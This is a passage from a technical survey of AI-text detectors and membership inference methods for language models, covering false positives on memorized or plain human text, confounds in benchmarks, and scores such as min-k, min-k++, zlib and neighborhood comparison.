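Either memorization or predictable writing could explain the human texts misclassified in *MAGE*. Li and colleagues took these texts from public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that language models may have been trained on them. But ROCStories, one of the three collections their classifiers flagged most often, consists of five-sentence stories about everyday events, which would be easy to predict without memorization.

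Some false positives may have little to do with low perplexity. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One of them, a widely downloaded classifier trained on English, flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Its AUC was 0.292, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text. A classifier can fail this way on a language it was not built for, whether or not any model memorized the passages.

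The right repair for a detector depends on why it flags human text. Li and colleagues moved their classifiers' cutoff using a sample of texts from the new collection, 0.1% of the data. The share of human texts flagged fell from 62% to 17%, though the share of machine texts caught also fell, from 98.75% to 80.5%. This helped because the classifiers already ranked most texts correctly, with an AUC of 0.93, and only the cutoff was badly placed. Moving a perplexity detector's cutoff would not solve the problem with the preamble. At 0.20 nats, the preamble scores lower than typical machine text, so a cutoff that catches the machine text also catches the preamble.

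### Whether the flag is correct in some sense

One reply to the Constitution example is that the detector made no mistake. Hans and colleagues describe their score as predicting how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text, Tian explains GPTZero in much the same way, and a model could have generated the Constitution.

How much someone concedes by giving this reply depends on the text. In the invented example, the 57 tokens after "We the People" have a total log-loss of about 2.9 nats, so a model given those three words would produce the rest of the preamble, word for word, about 5% of the time. For an original essay of 300 tokens with a log-loss of 1.9 nats per token, just under the cutoff, the model's probability of producing that exact essay is below $10^{-247}$. Most long texts that models generate are also this improbable, so the low probability doesn't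 show that a person wrote the essay. It does mean that "a model could have produced this" can only be a claim that the essay resembles what a model writes.

For a plagiarism check, the reply is good enough when the text is memorized, because a student who hands in the preamble as original work did not write it, whether the student copied it from a book or got it from a chatbot. The reply doesn't help a student whose own plain essay is flagged, because that student did not plagiarize.

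Resemblance to machine writing is not enough to support an accusation that an author used AI. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates judging whether a text resembles machine writing from establishing how it was produced, and from vouching that a given person wrote it in given circumstances. A perplexity score bears only on the first of these, while an accusation concerns the other two. Ars Technica recounts the case of a student who had to defend himself before an honor board after detectors flagged his work. He showed the board his document's editing history, and it found no evidence of cheating. The Authors Guild warns that an author can lose a publishing contract because of a false positive, and argues that publishers should never cancel a contract based on a detector's result alone.

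The reply also fails for filtering training data, where developers want to remove only generated text. A perplexity filter would discard the Constitution along with the chatbot output. It would discard every copy, because identical copies get identical scores, whereas deduplication would keep one. The filter would also remove a disproportionate amount of simple human prose.

### Trained classifiers and their error rates

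Many current detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers train a neural network to predict whether a text is labeled "human" or "machine", and the network can use any feature that separates the two groups. It need not compute perplexity, although the *MAGE* experiments show that it may learn to rely on something similar. Developers can counter this with hard-negative mining, which means finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retraining it on them. The research organization Epoch AI describes Pangram, a commercial detector, as a trained classifier that does not use perplexity.

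Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited Pangram, two other commercial detectors and an older open-source classifier. They assembled 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, and 992 news articles, blog posts, reviews and résumés. They then had each of four language models write a counterpart to every passage, matched in length and content. With a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's scale, the error rates were:

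| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed, by generating model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.03% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa's developers trained it on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its results show that training on labeled examples does not by itself make a detector reliable. Pangram made no errors on the 1,992 passages, but if the passages were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

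The audit gives only indirect evidence about memorized text. Project Gutenberg's novels are widely copied on the web, so language models have probably trained on many of them. But training on a passage a few times barely lowers its log-loss, and Jabarian and Imas did not measure which excerpts any model had memorized. The thousand excerpts from old novels may include few that a model has memorized as well as the preamble.

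Epoch AI's test of detector versions from June 2026 has the same limitation. It used 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 well-known writers, but a writer's fame doesn't guarantee that a model memorized a particular passage. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness, so a detector can use perplexity and still do well on published prose.

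A classifier could also do well on old texts because its developers trained it on those same texts with the label "human", and it might have memorized the labels. The blogger veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, tested this by buying 45 old books with no digital edition, scanning them and running all 2.9 million words through Pangram. Pangram marked four of 8,029 segments as wholly or partly AI. The text-recognition software, itself an AI system, caused all four by inventing tables that were not in the books. This is good evidence that Pangram can recognize human text it was not trained on. But the test can't show how Pangram treats text that language models have memorized, because no model could have trained on these books.

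The bias that Liang and colleagues measured has also shrunk, at least in the best detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined essays that applicants to an American master's program submitted before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, counting only its high-confidence verdicts, and Pangram flagged at least one from 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Weaker tools remain in use. In the Authors Guild's test, Pangram rated all ten articles 0% machine-written, while another detector, Sidekicker, rated each at least 71%.

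General-purpose models now match the specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and the detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. One member of the team works at Pangram's developer. The models sometimes gave an early date in a text as a reason for judging it human, but when the team changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed for each of the three leading models they tested.

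Memorization may even help a model that answers the question this way, because a model that can name the Constitution can also take into account who wrote it. A perplexity detector uses only the high probability the model gives to the document's words.

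## Membership inference on human text and on generated text

A perplexity detector can misclassify memorized human text as machine-generated. Membership inference based on the same scores can make the reverse error and classify machine-generated text as training data. A useful baseline for judging the size of this error is how well the scores identify training data when people wrote all the texts being compared.

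### Near-chance results on human text

Researchers call membership inference methods attacks because they first used them to test whether a model leaks private data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set. Members came from the training set and non-members from the test set, so both groups cover the same sources and years. One attack uses log-loss alone. The others adjust it, for example by subtracting the log-loss that a second model, called the reference model, assigns to the same text.

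On the largest model, plain log-loss had an AUC of 0.516 for Wikipedia articles and 0.513 for the Pile as a whole. Subtracting the reference model's log-loss raised these to 0.579 and 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub. These figures are consistent with the weak signal that Wei and colleagues found for passages inserted once.

Duan and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to training on a huge dataset for only about one pass. On models that had made several passes over their data, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. They also attribute it to unseen texts usually overlapping with the training data. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occur in the training data, as do 77% of those in the GitHub non-members. A model that has trained on most of a text's phrases will give the text a fairly low log-loss even if it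 never trained on the text itself.

To check the effect of overlap, they kept only the non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The AUC of plain log-loss on the largest model then rose everywhere:

| Source | All non-members | Non-members with little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 |
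| PubMed Central papers | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.878 |

Both columns use the same model and the same members, so the second does not reflect more memorization. The filter selects the non-members that least resemble the training data, and the model assigns those a lower likelihood. Duan and colleagues warn against building a benchmark this way, because the members and non-members no longer come from the same distribution.

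Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used the order of training to make a cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts a model has processed partway through training and the texts still to come are random draws from the same pool. Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, saved partway through training. The highest AUC was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.013, and no attack did significantly better than guessing.

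The results are somewhat better on newer models and more varied data. *OLMo-Detect* covers several stages of training and matches members to non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68, and plain log-loss averaged 0.65. Curated math problems raise these averages considerably, and on ordinary pre-training data log-loss reached only 0.56. Even that may be slightly too high, because *OLMo-Detect* also discards non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. It matches 13-token sequences, though, which recur less often than seven-word ones.

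Another attack takes much more compute because it requires training many reference models for comparison. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied it to models of up to a billion parameters. They found that it can succeed on pre-trained models, but its AUC stays below 0.7 in practical settings.

### Dates, topics and formatting that pass for memorization

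Earlier papers had reported much higher numbers. On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the best attack had an AUC of 0.839. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023.

Suppose a model finished training in 2020. It might give a 2016 article from its training data a log-loss of 2.8 nats and a 2023 article a log-loss of 3.1, because the newer article is full of names and products that did not exist when the model trained. A threshold of 3.0 labels both correctly, but only because the member is also the older article. Another 2016 article that was left out of the training data would probably also score about 2.8, and the same threshold would wrongly label it a member.

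Duan and colleagues measured the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward. On the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for plain log-loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference-based attack.

If the two groups differ in this way, it should be possible to separate them without any language model at all. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried this on eight published datasets. Their "blind" baselines were simple rules and word-count classifiers that never query the target model. On all eight, a baseline beat the best attack that anyone had reported. Six of the comparisons were:

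| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

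On WikiMIA, a rule that checks whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 beat the best attack. Topics can also reveal a text's date. The arXiv dataset compares papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a deadline that month.

The other datasets show how hard it is to remove such differences after the fact. The Gutenberg dataset uses members and non-members published in the same decades, but the non-members joined the site's catalog later. By then the site had changed the file extension in its standard preface from .htm to .html, and the baseline succeeded mostly because of clues like this one. In LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, software had translated the non-members' captions into English, so stray Russian letters and non-breaking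 spaces appeared almost only in members' captions.

These results don't prove that the attacks extract nothing from the models. An attack could combine a little real evidence of membership with a lot of evidence about dates, and its AUC would not show how much each contributed. An attack's success is evidence about the model only if the attack beats a blind baseline, and none of the published attacks did so on these datasets.

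*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended the test to newer text benchmarks and to models that process images. On a set of Flickr photographs, a classifier that used only features of the images had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.942 for the best attack. On a set whose non-members are pictures generated by DALL-E, the classifier had an AUC of 0.999 and the best attack 0.840. The baseline did worse than the attack on WikiMIA-hard, a version built to be more difficult, with an AUC of 0.577 against 0.640. It also failed on the images in LAION-MI, even though Das and colleagues had found clues in that dataset's captions.

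### Training text that is likely without being memorized

A fair set of non-members removes the differences in date and topic, but a true member can still have a low log-loss because it is easy to predict, rather than because the model memorized it. Counterfactual memorization excludes the effect of predictability by taking the difference in score between models that trained on a text and models that did not.

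*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the measure to exclude what it calls "common" memorization, such as general knowledge. Its experiments trained 400 models on different subsets of the same collection. Each document was in some subsets and missing from others, so the 400 models provided both averages for every document. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the documents with high values were mostly unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, lists and multilingual passages. A model could not easily predict such texts from the rest of the collection.

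Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a commercial model for such a test. Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the target model. They split a training sequence into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$, and compare the suffix's probability after its own prefix with its average probability after $c$ prefixes $q_i$ drawn at random from the training data:

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)},\qquad P(s)\approx\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)$$

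Suppose two suffixes each have a probability of 0.2 after their own prefixes. If the first averages 0.05 after random prefixes, its ratio is 4, and the model would often produce it without its own prefix. If the second averages 0.00001, its ratio is 20,000, so its probability depends heavily on its own prefix.

To test the ratio against counterfactual memorization, they chose 50 prefix–suffix pairs from Wikipedia text, each ending in a name. They trained a small GPT-2 model on all the text, then retrained it once for each pair with only that pair removed. Counterfactual memorization had a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking sequences but poor for predicting the exact amount of memorization, since this correlation leaves about half the variance unexplained.

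They then applied the ratio to two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, with up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers commonly call a training sequence memorized if the model gives its suffix a high enough probability after the prefix. For the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met this criterion had ratios too low to count as memorized under the new criterion, meaning their suffixes were statistically common. The share was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to well-known people and places. Even in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% were common.

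These percentages depend on the cutoff for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, at the average ratio of some suffixes known to be easy to predict, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular false positive rate.

The ratio also fails to account for text that is predictable from its own prefix, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3". Those numbers have almost no probability after a random prefix, so the ratio is large even though their counterfactual memorization is close to zero.

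For the same reason, the ratio cannot separate memorized text from the model's own output. A continuation the model generates is usually far more likely after its own prompt than after a random one. Tiwari and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their definition only to sequences known to be in the training data.

### Generated text in place of unseen text

Fair human-written non-members are hard to find, so some researchers use a model to generate non-members instead. A freshly generated text is almost certainly not in the training data, and the generator can imitate the topic and period of the members. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) tested whether such texts are a fair substitute.

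Their main target model was GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. They took human-written members and non-members from MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. They then gave a generator the first 30 tokens of each human non-member, and it continued the text to a length of up to 200 tokens. The generators were GPT-Neo itself, Pythia, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5.

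Finally, they ran five attacks on GPT-Neo, always with the same members but with a different set of non-members each time. Besides log-loss and the reference-based attack, they used min-k, which considers only a text's least likely tokens, a refinement called min-k++, and zlib, which divides the log-loss by the text's compressed size. An AUC above 0.5 means that members usually look more like training data than the non-members do. The results for Wikipedia were:

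| Source of the non-members | Log-loss | Min-k | Min-k++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

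The lowest AUC, 0.024, is for min-k++ on output from the target model, GPT-Neo. A random member outscores a random piece of this output only 2.4% of the time, so by this measure the output looks more like training data than the members do. Reversing the ranking would give a machine-text detector with an AUC of 0.976.

Koike and colleagues' theorem, that the same test is optimal for detection and membership inference, makes this result less surprising. A model's log-loss is often much lower on text it generated, but only very slightly lower on text it trained on once. But the members here are ordinary training texts, and the model has probably memorized few of them, so the experiment compares generated text with weakly memorized text. Members repeated as often in the training data as the US Constitution would have much lower log-losses, and the AUCs could be quite different.

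The ranking can reverse even when the target did not write the text. Plain log-loss, min-k and min-k++ all have AUCs below 0.5 for every generator in the table, and log-loss has its lowest AUC on text from Llama 3.1, a newer model from a different developer. The reference-based attack fails on the target's own output, with an AUC of 0.061, but not on text from GPT-3.5, where its AUC is 0.613. A second model's score can cancel out predictability common to both models, but not predictability specific to the target.

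Zlib's AUC stays above 0.5 in every row, but it rises from 0.623 with human non-members to 0.958 with text from Llama 2. The members are the same in every row, and so is the target's memory of them, so the increase can only come from properties of the generated text, such as how well it compresses. The substitution therefore affects zlib too, but in the opposite direction. Naseh and Mireshghallah describe zlib as more robust, which is too generous if the aim is to measure membership.

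The human row is not a clean measure of membership. Its log-loss AUC of 0.657 is much higher than the 0.516 that Duan and colleagues found with ordinary Wikipedia non-members, and close to the 0.666 they found after removing non-members that overlapped with the training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah chose subsets of MIMIR with reduced overlap, so the filter probably explains most of the human result. Wang and colleagues report that on some MIMIR splits, a word-count classifier that never queries the model reaches an AUC of up to 0.86. These problems don't affect the finding that generated texts reverse the ranking.

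On arXiv papers, the effect is weaker and less uniform. Min-k++ again almost completely reverses the ranking on the target's own output, with an AUC of 0.034. But plain log-loss has an AUC of 0.694 on text from Llama 2 and 0.613 on text from GPT-3.5, so members still tend to have lower loss than text generated by those models.

The effect probably also depends on how the generators sampled their text, and different settings could change its size or even its direction. Base models that sample at temperature 1 tend to give their own long outputs a higher perplexity than human text. GPT-Neo is a base model, yet its own continuations scored as more familiar than the members. The continuations may have been too short for errors to accumulate, or the sampling may have favored likely tokens.

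### Consequences for an audit

Suppose a news company wants to know whether a model trained on its archive. An auditor has no similar articles that the model certainly hasn't seen, so the auditor generates some. The archive averages a log-loss of 2.8 nats under the target model, and the generated articles average 2.3. Because the archive is less predictable than text the model has never trained on, the auditor concludes that the company has no case. But if comparable human articles that the model never trained on would average 2.9 nats, training lowered the archive's log-loss by 0.1 nats. The auditor misses this difference because the generated articles are 0.6 nats more predictable than the unseen human ones.

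With an attack like zlib, the auditor could make the opposite error and accuse the developer of using the archive when the model had never trained on it, because generated articles might look much less like training data than the archive does. The result of the audit would then depend on the choice of attack and generator, which are unrelated to how the developer trained the model.

People can also make this mistake with text they generated themselves, for example when a company writes test questions with a language model and then checks whether another model has trained on them. Low log-losses may only mean that a language model wrote the questions. Low log-losses on machine-translated and machine-paraphrased texts are similarly hard to interpret, and Naseh and Mireshghallah advise against using translations as unseen text.

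### Estimating the gap and subtracting it

In the news company's case, the auditor could correct the comparison by estimating the 0.6 nats and subtracting them. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. Their method is for dataset inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection rather than on a single text. Using many texts helps because a difference too small to detect in one can be clear in the average of a thousand. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference on language models works only when many documents are available.

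Ordinary dataset inference compares the suspect collection with a held-out set of similar texts that the model certainly did not train on. If the suspect texts look significantly more familiar to the model, the investigator concludes that it trained on them. Zhao and colleagues found that the test can fail even in a favorable case. They shuffled a single blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and compared two groups of the remaining posts. The test wrongly identified one group as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less, when the usual cutoff is 0.05. Each post has its own subject, so even a random division left the two groups with somewhat different words. A dishonest author could exploit this by deliberately supplying held-out texts that differ from the suspect ones.

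They solve this by generating the held-out set from the suspect texts themselves. They cut the texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a generator, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. The generator then receives the beginning of each remaining snippet and writes a new ending. The original endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set. The generated endings are much closer to the originals than simple paraphrases are. A small classifier distinguished GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.990, but its AUC was only 0.522 for the fine-tuned generator's endings.

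Some difference between real and generated text remains, and the next step is to estimate it. Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell generated endings from real ones. One classifier sees only the text. The other also sees the target model's scores, such as log-loss and min-k. Let $c_{\text{text}}$ and $c_{\text{comb}}$ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to an ending being generated. The test asks whether the scores improve the separation:

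$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{real}})\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{real}})\right]$$

If the text-only classifier gives generated endings an average score of 0.53 and real ones 0.47, its gap is 0.06. If the combined classifier gives them 0.56 and 0.44, its gap is 0.12. The method attributes 0.06 of the combined classifier's gap to the generator's style and the other 0.06 to membership.

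The method classified the blog posts correctly. For posts the model had trained on, the target's scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). For other posts, the AUC went from 0.538 to 0.539 (p = 0.13). With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method also correctly classified every subset of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues report. Without the calibration, the test classified both members and non-members as training data.

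Some of the results were close to the significance threshold. The p-value was 0.04 for Wikipedia members, just below the threshold, and 0.06 for non-members from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, just above it. The target's scores raised the AUC by 2.5 percentage points on two subsets of non-members, court opinions and proceedings of the European Parliament, but by only 0.8 points on Wikipedia members.

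The correction assumes that the text-only classifier detects every difference between real and generated text that influences the target model's scores. If it misses any, adding the scores would better separate the two kinds of text even if the model had never trained on the suspect texts, and the method would count the improvement as evidence of membership. This assumption is hard to meet, because a language model's probabilities are a good detector of generated text, as Naseh and Mireshghallah's results show. The text-only classifier is a two-layer network trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated endings. Zhao and colleagues tried larger classifiers, including one built on Llama 3 8B, and none did better. But they note that large classifiers easily overfit such small samples, so the result is only moderate evidence that no differences remain undetected.

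Another safeguard uses the direction of the difference in scores. Generated endings are usually simpler than human ones and have lower perplexity, whereas training on the suspect texts lowers the perplexity of the real endings. Zhao and colleagues therefore constrain the combined classifier to treat low perplexity only as a sign of a real ending. This protects against false accusations as long as generated text scores as more familiar to the target model than unseen human text does. If it scores as less familiar, the generator's style and membership shift the scores in the same direction, and the constraint no longer helps. Zhao and colleagues include zlib among the scores that rate generated text as more familiar, but Naseh and Mireshghallah found the opposite for zlib in their experiment. The texts and generators differed, so both findings may be right, and an auditor would have to check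 the direction for each new generator.

The generated text also has to be close to the original from the start. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their generator's endings with GPT-4's paraphrases, the test failed to detect the members, with a p-value of 1.0. The text alone distinguished the originals from the paraphrases so well that the target's scores added nothing. Even with a good generator, the test has to pool many snippets, so it can support a claim about an archive but not about a single article. The result was significant for most of the datasets with fewer than 500 snippets, each paired with a generated ending, and for all of them with 1,000.

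## Corrections that use only the target model

Zhao and colleagues' correction requires a whole archive and a trained generator. Many simpler corrections work on a single text and take their probabilities from the target model alone, sometimes adding a small tool such as a file compressor. They all estimate how hard the text should be for the model to predict, then adjust for that difficulty to measure how much easier the text is than expected.

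Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, write the general rule for membership inference as

$$L(x)-d(x)<\gamma$$

where $L(x)$ is the text's log-loss, $d(x)$ is an estimate of its difficulty and $\gamma$ is a threshold. Suppose a nursery rhyme has a log-loss of 1.5 nats and a legal notice has 2.5. If texts like the rhyme normally score 1.6 and texts like the notice 3.5, the rhyme is 0.1 nats easier than expected and the notice 1.0. The notice is then the better candidate for memorization, although plain log-loss ranks the rhyme first.

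*TRAP* describes most memorization scores as comparisons between the model's probability for a token and the token's probability under some reference, and points out that the reference determines what counts as memorization. If the reference also comes from the target model, training on a text can change both probabilities.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use the word "calibration" both for estimating $d(x)$ and for choosing $\gamma$. Estimating $d(x)$ changes how a method ranks texts, while choosing $\gamma$ only sets the threshold within that ranking. Mattern and colleagues do both, subtracting a difficulty score and then adjusting the threshold until the false positive rate is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%.

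A threshold gives the chosen error rate only on the population used to set it. Suppose the log-loss of new human texts is normally distributed with a mean of 3.0 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold that flags texts below 1.84 nats then flags 1% of them. If plainly written essays average 2.4 nats with the same spread, it flags 13% of them. If famous documents average 0.8 nats with a standard deviation of 0.3, it flags almost all of them.

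In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) chose a threshold that maximized accuracy on excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from a collection called Books3 to see whether GPT-3 had trained on them. In nearly 90% of these books, the method flagged more than half the excerpts. But all the negative examples used to choose the threshold were new books, so the false positive rate for older books that GPT-3 had not trained on remains unknown.

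Moving the threshold can also make a detector miss most machine text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a trained classifier that flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts at its default threshold. A stricter threshold removed all these false positives, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of machine texts. This classifier does not use likelihood directly, but a likelihood score has the same problem when the scores of human and machine texts overlap.

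### Compressed size as a measure of difficulty

The zlib correction takes its estimate of difficulty from an ordinary file compressor. Zlib, the compressor, replaces repeated strings with short references and gives common symbols short codes. The method divides the text's log-loss by its compressed size $Z(x)$:

$$\text{zlib score}=\frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}$$

A text that repeats one phrase many times has a low log-loss, but it also compresses to a very small size, so the division raises its score again. The correction works only for repetition within a text, because the compressor has no information about English or famous documents. The preamble to the US Constitution compresses about as well as other formal prose of its length, so its low log-loss still gives it a low zlib score. A fluent paragraph that the target model generated gets a low score for the same reason.

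### The least likely tokens

Shi and colleagues' method, Min-K%, or min-k for short, ignores most of the text. They expected a text outside the training data to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and a training text to contain fewer of them. The method selects the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set $S$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{min-k}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

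A high average counts as evidence of membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. On their benchmark WikiMIA, where dates alone separate members from non-members, min-k had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for log-loss. The improvement is much smaller on MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same sources. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a successor to min-k, reports AUCs close to 0.5 for min-k on several MIMIR subsets.

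Min-k scores a text by the raw log-probabilities of its least likely tokens, without subtracting any estimate of how difficult the text is. A text with no rare words therefore gets a good score whether or not the model trained on it. Generated text also scores well, because a model that samples at a low temperature seldom outputs an unlikely token. Even the least likely fifth of its tokens have fairly high probabilities.

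### Each token against the model's own prediction

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, add a difficulty estimate for every token. At each position they compute the log-probability that the model should expect if its own prediction is right, and how much that log-probability varies:

$$\mu_t=\sum_v p_v\log p_v,\qquad \sigma_t=\sqrt{\sum_v p_v\,(\log p_v-\mu_t)^2}$$

The token's score is its distance from the expectation, in standard deviations:

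$$s_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Since $\mu_t$ is the negative entropy, the numerator is entropy minus surprisal. The score is positive when the token was less surprising than average under the model's predicted distribution. As in min-k, the method then averages the lowest $k$% of the scores. The calculation takes one pass through the target model.

Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that training on continuous data, such as images, tends to place examples at or near local maxima of the model's probability, where a small change in any one part makes the example less likely. They found this pattern when they changed single pixels in an image generator's training images. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text they check whether the token is likely compared with the alternatives.

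For an example, take a model with a vocabulary of ten words that scores "the old ferry left early" after the word "Yesterday":

| Word | Probability | Probabilities of the other nine words | $\log p$ | $\mu_t$ | $\sigma_t$ | $s_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.056 each | −0.69 | −1.79 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.089 each | −1.61 | −2.26 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| ferry | 0.20 | 0.70 for "train", 0.0125 for each of the rest | −1.61 | −1.01 | 1.23 | −0.49 |
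| left | 0.91 | 0.01 each | −0.09 | −0.50 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| early | 0.20 | 0.70 for "late", 0.0125 for each of the rest | −1.61 | −1.01 | 1.23 | −0.49 |

"Old" and "ferry" have the same probability, so min-k scores them the same. But "old" was the most probable word at a point where the model spread its probability over many words, whereas the model gave "train" a much higher probability than "ferry". With $k$ at 40%, min-k++ averages the two lowest scores and gives the sentence a score of −0.49.

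With LLaMA-13B on WikiMIA's 32-token texts, both parts of the correction helped. The AUC was 0.680 with raw log-probabilities, 0.773 after subtracting $\mu_t$, 0.750 after dividing by $\sigma_t$, and 0.848 after doing both. Some of this improvement may come from the texts' dates rather than their membership in the training data. On MIMIR, averaged over seven sources with the largest Pythia model, the AUC was 0.587 for min-k++, 0.559 for min-k and 0.549 for log-loss. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) continued the training of a small Pythia model and found that min-k++ was the best method when the texts of interest were mixed with 500 million other tokens, but no better than guessing when they were mixed with 5 billion.

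The justification also applies to some generated text. Training may make a text's tokens the model's top choices, but text generated at temperature zero consists of top choices too. Zhang and colleagues proposed running min-k++ while a model writes, so that the model can stop when it begins to recite training data. To simulate this, they joined Wikipedia passages from outside the training data to passages from inside it and scored the result in pieces of 32 tokens. With LLaMA-13B, min-k++ had an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.584 for min-k. In real use, however, the text around a recited passage would be the model's own output, which can also score high. The simulation contained only Wikipedia text, so it didn't measure how many false alarms that output would cause.

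### The text against altered versions of itself

Mattern and colleagues estimate difficulty by changing words. Their neighborhood attack makes $n$ slightly altered copies of a text, called neighbors, and uses their average log-loss as the difficulty:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

BERT, a model that fills in missing words, generates the replacements. Given only a blank in "The movie was ___", BERT might replace "great" with "bad", so Mattern and colleagues gave it a blurred version of the original word. They used 100 neighbors per text, each with one word replaced.

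They tested the attack on versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 8.3% of the news summaries used in fine-tuning, 7.4% of the tweets and 2.3% of the Wikipedia texts. Log-loss alone identified 3.5%, 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively.

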